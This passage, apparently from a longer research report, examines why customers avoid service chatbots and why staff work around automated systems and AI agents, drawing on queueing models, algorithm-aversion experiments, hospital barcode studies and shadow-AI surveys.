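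Faster access to a person after a failure also made participants more willing to choose the bot. To estimate how much this could save a firm, the researchers put the participants' preferences into a queueing model. If customers the bot couldn't help waited 10% less than those who went straight to a person, the firm could cut its staffing costs by up to 14.7%. All three remedies together cut them by up to 19.7%. The savings were largest when the wait for a person was moderate, and small when it was very short or so long that people used the bot anyway.

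The model keeps the average wait the same, so customers who go straight to a person wait longer than before. Part of the saving comes from making the direct route worse, which is unfair to anyone who can't use a chat or already knows that the bot can't help. A firm is less able to do this where the law guarantees a quick answer from a person, as in Spain. Holding a customer's place in the queue avoids the problem because nobody moves back.

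The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, emphasizes planning more. A firm that assumes customers will choose the fastest route may invest in the wrong technology, hire the wrong number of staff and end up with higher costs. In the refund example, such a firm would expect everyone to try the bot first and only 60% to need a clerk. If half the customers went straight to a clerk, clerks would have to serve 80% of them all.

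### When people learn that a caller is a bot

The strongest evidence of prejudice comes from sales calls, where the customer faces no queue or transfer. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were called by either a chatbot or a human worker. The bot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a bot, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when it disclosed this before the conversation.

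How the service is arranged can't explain that drop. But a person who hangs up on an unwanted sales call loses nothing, whereas the customer with the cracked dishwasher still needs her money back. The effect was also much smaller in a setting closer to everyday business. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls from a voice bot to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced the response rate by about 11%.

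*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent that identified itself as AI with human chat staff on 20 websites. Among visitors who engaged with the chat, 11.26% bought something or took a similar step with the AI, and 11.20% did so with the staff. The comparison leaves out the visitors most relevant here, those who saw that the chat was an AI and never wrote to it. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent.

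These results come from tasks and outcomes too different to show that prejudice against machines has faded since 2019. People sometimes prefer a machine. According to Mendoza College of Business, shoppers buying embarrassing products such as diarrhoea medicine would rather deal with a chatbot than a person.

### What customers say and what they do

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% said that firms using generative AI in customer service must offer a way to reach a person.

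The bot in the refund example fails 60% of the time. If customers did as they said, 73% of those it failed would not come back, so it would lose 44% of all customers after one contact. That assumes every failure is a bad experience. On Taobao, customers whose request was beyond the agent rated the chat as highly as chats handled by a person throughout, so a failure followed by a prompt handoff may do much less harm.

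Stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been open to using a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact. Gartner attributes the gap to past experiences, but part of it must be because some companies didn't offer a chatbot.

The 7% is close to the 8% that Gartner (2023) found in a survey of 497 customers three years earlier. But Gartner reports that the use of outside AI tools such as ChatGPT for service problems has nearly doubled over the past year, and that customers are now about three times as likely to use one as a company's own chatbot. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general dislike of machines.

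Customers don't have to get past an outside tool such as ChatGPT to reach a clerk, and the firm doesn't run it. The second difference may matter as much as the first. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and others in which customers disliked service bots because they saw them as a way for the firm to save money at their expense. Shorter queues might not win over customers who distrust the firm for this reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ChatGPT can explain a warranty or draft a complaint but can't approve the shop's refund.

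Gartner also asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds. The most common answer was the option to switch to a person if needed. This fits gatekeeper aversion better than prejudice, though this evidence is also self-reported.

### A field trial that could settle it

Usage figures can't show whether customers want to avoid an agent if they have no choice about using it. Wang and colleagues report that before the experiment, no inquiry on Taobao reached a worker until a rule-based chatbot had sorted it. The experiment measured how customers reacted to the agent, but not whether they would have chosen it.

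A study of job interviews is a better model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or, for about 13,400 of them, a choice between the two. A service firm could offer the same choice, but it would also have to vary what happens after a failure.

An experiment could let customers choose between going straight to a person and trying a first stage that might be quicker. For half of them, the first stage would be an AI agent. For the other half, it would be a junior employee with the same powers and a similar success rate. The firm would truthfully tell customers which one they would get. If the first stage failed, half of each group would join the back of the queue and half would keep their place. The main outcome would be the share of customers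 who skip the first stage.

If customers are prejudiced against machines, more of them should skip the AI than the junior employee, even when a failure has little consequence for them. If they dislike going through a gatekeeper, they should be more willing to try either one when they would keep their place in the queue after a failure. If algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion, the difference between the shares who skip the AI and the junior employee should be larger among customers who would have to join the back of the queue.

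The firm would need about 1,570 customers each for the AI and the junior employee to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between them. To test whether the gap changes by five points with the queue, it would need about 3,140 customers in each of the four groups, or 12,500 in all. A large retailer could recruit that many in days.

Customers should stay in the same group for several months. Their first choice will mostly reflect their experience with other firms' chatbots, so the firm can only learn from later choices whether a better arrangement makes them more willing to use the agent. The firm would also have to count people who phone or give up, because they may be the most determined to avoid the agent.

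The hardest part would be making the junior employee comparable to the AI agent. A person types more slowly, so the firm would have to delay the agent's replies or show customers the expected time for each first stage. Otherwise some customers would choose the agent for its speed, which could hide a prejudice against it.

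## Why staff work around automated systems

A customer who distrusts a shop's agent can phone instead or shop elsewhere, but an employee usually has to use the software her employer bought. Because she works with it every day, she learns which fields it requires, which mistakes it repeats and which colleague can fix a problem over the phone. This knowledge helps her work around the software, and her manager may not notice when she does.

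### What counts as a workaround

In 1986, Gasser defined working around a computer system as using it "in ways for which it was not designed", or avoiding it and doing the work by other means. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, quotes this definition and widens it, drawing on more than 300 articles. Alter defines a workaround as a deliberate change to an existing way of working that gets people past an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle may be a broken machine, a slow procedure or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the firm's or the worker's own. The definition excludes accidents and formal redesign projects.

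Staff could work around an AI agent in at least six ways. The older examples in the table all come from Alter's review.

| Form | What a refund clerk might do | Older example | What the agent's log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | Assess the photographs without the agent | Clinicians write patient details on paper and type them in later | Nothing |
| Override the system | Reject the agent's decision and pay | Staff switch off alarms that keep sounding for no reason | An override |
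| Feed it false inputs | Tick "photo received" when there is none | Call-centre staff invent data to get an insurance quote | An ordinary case |
| Comply only on paper | Approve every decision unread | Employees press the return key until a training course ends | A completed review |
| Use an unapproved tool | Paste the complaint into her own chatbot | Hotel staff use the guests' faster network for work | Nothing |
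| Go straight to a colleague | Phone somebody who can approve $640 | Staff use informal channels because an official source is too hard to use | Nothing |

Of the six workarounds, only an override leaves an accurate record. False inputs and paper compliance are worse than no record, because they give the manager apparent proof that the system works. The workarounds also reflect different attitudes. A clerk who pastes complaints into her own chatbot has nothing against AI, so a firm that calls all six "resistance" will misunderstand its staff.

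### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Psychologists have argued that people overreact when a machine errs. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using their test scores, work experience and other data. A statistical model using the same data predicted better than the participants did.

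Some participants first watched the model predict the results of 15 students and learned the right answer each time. Others saw only their own predictions, or both, or neither. Everyone then had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and they earned $1 for each of those predictions that was close to the truth.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make predictions had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had watched it predict better than they did. The result was the same in another experiment where the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

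People don't necessarily start out hostile to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This result is compatible with algorithm aversion if people begin by trusting algorithms and turn against them after seeing errors.

Staff can see many of an agent's errors and few of its successes. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 refunds right, and customers complain about 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. A clerk who handles only complaints sees 40 mistakes and no successes. She may distrust the agent far more than it deserves, even if she reacts reasonably to each mistake, because she sees a biased sample of its work.

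Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) tested a remedy in a second set of experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 100. Participants could rely on a model, and they knew its predictions were off by 17.5 points on average.

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
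| Accept every prediction unchanged | 32% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 10 points | 76% |

People with some control over the model's predictions made smaller errors and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model. Those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points moved it by 4.7 on average. At worst, if every change went the wrong way, changes of that size would raise an average error from 17.5 to 22.2. In a later experiment, allowing very small adjustments led about as many people to use the model as allowing larger ones.

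The 68% who rejected the unchangeable model had not watched it fail and knew only its average error, so they may have objected to giving up all control rather than to any particular mistake. This is close to the rival explanation that people avoid a system when it doesn't fit the work. The participants had no information that the model lacked, so they could seldom improve on it. But a clerk might know something the agent doesn't, such as that one courier damaged a whole truckload on Tuesday. If she can't correct the agent, it is less useful to her than its average accuracy suggests.

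Nobody in these experiments used an AI agent, and letting people make small changes to the output is harder when that output is a yes-or-no decision. A clerk can adjust a $60 refund by $5, but can only accept or reverse the decision to approve it.

### Nurses and barcodes

Hospitals provide the most detailed evidence that staff bypass systems for practical reasons. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Before giving a drug, a nurse was supposed to scan the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband so that a computer could check the drug, dose, time and patient. Staff had to go through this automated check many times a day, though it didn't use AI.

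The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed 29 of them, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. Some labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Some computer carts didn't fit through the door and stayed in the corridor, where a nurse scanning a patient in bed couldn't see the warning on the screen. After some batteries failed, staff kept all the batteries charging continually, which made them fail sooner.

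Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient checks. The system asked them for a reason each time.

| Reason the nurse gave | Drug scans | Patient scans |
|---|---|---|
| It would not scan (no cause given) | 24,620 | 318 |
| No readable barcode on the drug or wristband | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Equipment failure, such as a dead battery | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning conflicted with the work, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
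| Scanning was slower or harder than the alternative | 35 | 12 |
| No need to scan | 3 | 1 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

*The table leaves out some smaller categories, and some categories overlap.*

The best evidence that nurses bypassed a system that didn't work comes from the researchers, who saw the smudged labels and oversized carts themselves. The override log also strongly supports this view, if the reasons nurses entered are true. More than three quarters of the drug overrides were put down to "it would not scan", and only four of nearly 38,000 overrides amounted to saying that the check was pointless. But a nurse in a hurry would be unlikely to write that she couldn't be bothered, and "it would not scan" is a safe answer because nobody can check it later.

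The log also doesn't show the most worrying workarounds. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and their own belts, or wore several on one arm. Scanning a copy saves a trip to the bedside, but the computer records a correct check even if the wrong patient is in the bed. Other nurses trusted the scanner too much and stopped reading the drug's label, which is also a workaround because the rules required both checks. Neither aversion to algorithms nor a faulty scanner explains this excessive trust.

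The scanner did catch mistakes. Over a later 12-month period, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, nearly four per 1,000 scans. If the overridden scans would have revealed mistakes at the same rate, nurses missed about 150 warnings a month. The true number could be lower if nurses took extra care when overriding, or higher if they overrode because they were rushed. Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm.

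*Why work around the process*, which examined employees' decisions in six organisations, also traces workarounds to a mismatch, here between people's goals and the official process. Employees explaining their own rule-breaking have an obvious reason to blame the process, so an experiment is a useful check. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025) asked 15 people, mostly students, who didn't know the study was about workarounds, to type records into three simple programs. Each person had 45 records that didn't fit the form, such as an exam mark of 105 where the form's maximum was 100.

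Participants gave up on only 22 of the 675 awkward records. For the rest, they changed the data, used a field meant for something else, explained the problem in a comment box or left something out. None of the participants had a job to protect or a history with the software, so the experiment shows that a bad fit between forms and records is enough to cause workarounds. It doesn't show that bad fit causes most workarounds at work, because the forms offered no proper way to enter these records.

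Hospitals still have this problem with newer equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, found that poor fit with clinical work could easily undo the technology's gains in accuracy.

### Workarounds that keep AI in use

Some workarounds exist because staff want an AI system to succeed. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's account of a university project. Lee wanted colleagues with no technical training to be able to ask Microsoft's Copilot about spending from a staff development fund. A single faculty's records would run to more than 35,000 rows a year, too many for Copilot to take in at once. So Lee wrote a program that condensed the records into short reports for Copilot to read.

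By Lee's account, the only one we have, the politics took more effort than the programming. A manager publicly questioned Lee's job title, a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing, and progress once stopped for months until a senior academic intervened. Whoever was right, the technical lesson is that colleagues would see a Copilot that could answer questions about the fund, with no sign that it relied on a private program. The university might find out only when the program broke or Lee left.

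Unapproved AI tools are much more common. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water companies between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one organisation reported unapproved use, and one interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it. Staff used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations and write code. They did so to save time, because official tools arrived late or did less, and because some company databases dated from the 1980s.

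These employees bypassed the official system because they wanted more AI. The interviewees saw little malice in this, but staff had put engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code containing personal information into outside tools.

The interviewees reported that staff used unapproved chat tools, but no unapproved agents. This is weak evidence that such agents weren't in use, because the interviewees were mostly senior people describing what they could see. Several admitted that they couldn't see what staff did on personal phones, and that some administrators could install whatever they liked. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use of any kind had blocked public AI tools early, which may have stopped the practice or only hidden it.

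### Distrust and fear for jobs

Two surveys from the spring of 2026 seem to show workers resisting company AI. WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software to help employees use other software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all.

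The article's headline says 80% of workers "outright refuse" to adopt AI, but the figures don't support that. WalkMe's report says that the non-users weren't resisting and that nobody had reached them. Doing one task by hand in 30 days is also a very low threshold. An employee with 40 chances a month to use AI who skips it 2% of the time has a 55% chance of skipping it at least once.

The survey has better evidence of distrust. Only 9% of workers trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives. But only 21% of workers thought they had adequate tools, while 88% of executives thought workers had them, and a third of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved. Inadequate tools and unclear rules could explain much of why workers bypass AI, even if everyone trusted it.

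Writer, which sells AI agents, surveyed 2,400 office workers, half of them executives, with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. "Sabotage" included deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also using unapproved AI tools, so the 29% could include employees who like AI but prefer ChatGPT to their company's chatbot.

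Among employees who admitted to sabotage, 30% cited fear for their jobs, the only reason mentioned in the article's headline. They make up about 9% of all employees. Almost as many (28%) cited security risks, 26% said AI reduced their creativity or value, and 26% blamed a badly executed strategy. Some evidently gave more than one reason.

Fear and distrust call for different responses. Making an agent more accurate would reassure a clerk who doubts its answers, but it would alarm one who thinks it will replace her. Her fear would have some basis, since 69% of the executives in the same survey were planning layoffs related to AI. Another finding was that 60% were considering cutting employees who refuse to use AI, which gives a frightened employee a good reason to pretend to use it.

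Staff may also work around agents out of pride. At the meal-delivery company that Zhang and Narayandas studied, AI suggestions made staff less likely to end the day unhappy, but also less likely to end it very happy. Staff said in interviews that solving a customer's problem was rewarding. The study didn't measure whether staff bypassed the AI, but people who enjoy the interesting cases may well keep some of them away from an agent.

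### Could late handoffs and bypass feed each other?

Suppose a shop assistant asks the company's agent about a difficult return. The agent tries several things that don't help, and she reaches a specialist half an hour late. Next time she contacts the specialist directly. Her request then delays the cases that the agent hands over, so more of her colleagues lose patience with the agent.

The effect on the queue could be large. Say that assistants have N = 20 requests an hour, the agent fails on a share f = 0.4 of them, and a share b of requests skip the agent altogether. If the skipped requests are no harder than the rest, the specialist receives

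λ = N × (f + b(1 − f))

requests an hour. She can handle 12. The queueing formula from the dishwasher example gives these waits:

| Share that skips the agent | Requests an hour for the specialist | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 10 min |
| 10% | 9.2 | 16 min |
| 20% | 10.4 | 33 min |
| 30% | 11.6 | 145 min |

If a third of the requests skip the agent, the specialist never catches up.

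The queue for the specialist limits this bypassing, however, because an assistant who skips the agent has to join it. As with the customer and the refund bot, trying the agent first saves time on average if the agent takes less than (1 − f)W minutes, where W is the wait for the specialist. That limit is 6 minutes when the wait is 10 minutes, and 20 minutes when the wait is 33. An assistant who cares only about time should therefore go back to the agent as the queue grows.

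The loop continues only if something overcomes this brake. Assistants might believe that the agent fails much more often than it does, as the clerk who sees only complaints probably would. Or they might avoid the queue by phoning a specialist they know. The caller then hardly waits, but the specialist drops what she is doing and everyone in the queue waits longer. Customers usually can't do this, so the loop may be more dangerous among staff.

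| Link in the loop | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Late handoffs reduce trust in the agent | Taobao customers gave low ratings after late handoffs | They were customers, and nobody randomised the timing |
| Less trust leads to more bypass | People who saw a model's errors chose it less, as Dietvorst and colleagues found | Strong for statistical forecasts, inferred for agents |
| Bypass adds to the queue for a person | None of these studies measured it | Inferred |
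| A longer queue delays handoffs | Queueing theory | Follows if the firm adds no staff |

The third link has the weakest support. WalkMe's respondents who avoided AI did the work themselves, which takes them more time but doesn't necessarily add to a specialist's workload. WalkMe's chief executive told Fortune that the handoff between people and agents is "where trust lives". That is plausible, but the survey results he was discussing don't show whether it is true.

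A firm could test the loop by giving handoffs from randomly chosen teams priority in the specialists' queue and checking months later whether those teams skip the agent less often than the others. The teams would need separate specialists, because otherwise faster service for one team would slow service for the others.

### When bypass protects people and when it hides failures

A nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it may save a life. Koppel and colleagues also doubt that it is sensible to require nurses to wake patients to scan their wristbands. Similarly, a clerk who notices that the agent has been rejecting valid claims protects her customers by handling those claims herself.

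But unless she reports it, the agent will keep rejecting valid claims on everyone else's shifts. Her bypass also makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose it gets 95% of 800 easy claims right and 40% of 200 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 84%. If clerks quietly take 150 of the hard claims, the agent's success rate on the remaining 850 is 92%. A manager who sees that rise might decide that the agent needs fewer clerks behind it, even though the rate rose because clerks were handling the hard claims.

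False records do similar damage. Alter cites social workers who marked cases as complete while still reviewing them, so they could meet a target and still do right by their clients. Each family may have been better off, but anyone using those records to plan staffing would have misjudged how many social workers the agency needed. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one.

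Switching off a check is riskier, because the person who does it rarely bears the consequences. At an AT&T telephone station that served New York's airports, the alarms that warned when the station was running on batteries had been disabled because of false alarms. When the power failed, a series of errors turned a manageable fault into one that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. This is an extreme case of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley blamed on false alarms.

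Staff can also keep using a workaround after it has served its purpose. Alter describes a factory where engineers set up a manual procedure to handle a new grinding machine's early problems. The operators came to depend on the procedure and wouldn't let the engineers remove it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for giving people slight control over the output, because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned that control at random. In their last experiment, people who could adjust the model kept their confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to continue using it. Limited adjustment also gave better results over time than unlimited adjustment. A firm could apply this by letting clerks change an agent's refund within a narrow range without approval, though none of these studies tested that.

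When a system doesn't fit the work, the obvious remedy is to fix the obstacle. One of the hospital groups replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policy reduced several workarounds, but they give no figures and had no comparison group. They expect little from repeating the rules or adding new ones, and think following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

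To discourage unapproved AI use, many of the Australian companies offered an approved tool, usually Copilot. Interviewees thought this reduced the use of outside tools but did not end it. Some companies blocked outside tools, but others feared that blocking would push staff onto their own phones, where, one interviewee said, "we can't see it at all". These accounts rely on managers' impressions rather than measurements.

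A direct route to a person might help with AI agents. If staff could send a case straight to a specialist by choosing a reason from a short list, instead of phoning, the firm could count these overrides. The list should include "I don't trust this answer" and leave out anything as vague as "it would not scan", because most people would choose that. The direct route might also attract more requests than the phone did, so the firm would have to watch the specialists' queue.

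### Finding the bypass in the data

An agent's log doesn't include cases that never reached the agent, so the firm needs a count from another source. If the warehouse received 1,000 damaged items last month and the agent's log has 820 of them, the other 180 were handled without the agent.

False inputs often leave a pattern. Alter mentions software that couldn't issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier gave them something free. An auditor could spot this workaround from the repeated five-dollar orders. At the shop, a clerk might approve each of the agent's decisions in two seconds, or a required field might have the same entry in a hundred cases. A hospital could look for two patients in different rooms whose wristbands were apparently scanned seconds apart. Zaheri and colleagues suggest that when staff frequently use the comment box for the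 same kind of information, the form lacks a field for it.

Network monitoring can detect outside AI tools, but only on the company's own devices and connections. One Australian company's software for catching data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The count is a poor measure of how many people were involved or how much harm resulted, since one person can trigger many alerts.

Someone also has to watch people work to find workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals, which should show their usual behavior better than asking them would. A firm could instead pick 200 finished cases at random and ask the staff involved how they had handled them. If staff had bypassed the agent in 30 of them, the true share across all cases would probably be between 10% and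 20%.

Staff will answer audits honestly only if it is safe. Alter cites a company whose quality-control group made other departments fill in forms about their project plans. People entered invalid data to gain time, and the study concluded that tighter control could produce more false data. If the 30 clerks who admit bypassing an agent in the first audit receive warnings, everyone will probably claim in the second to use it as intended, even if they don't.
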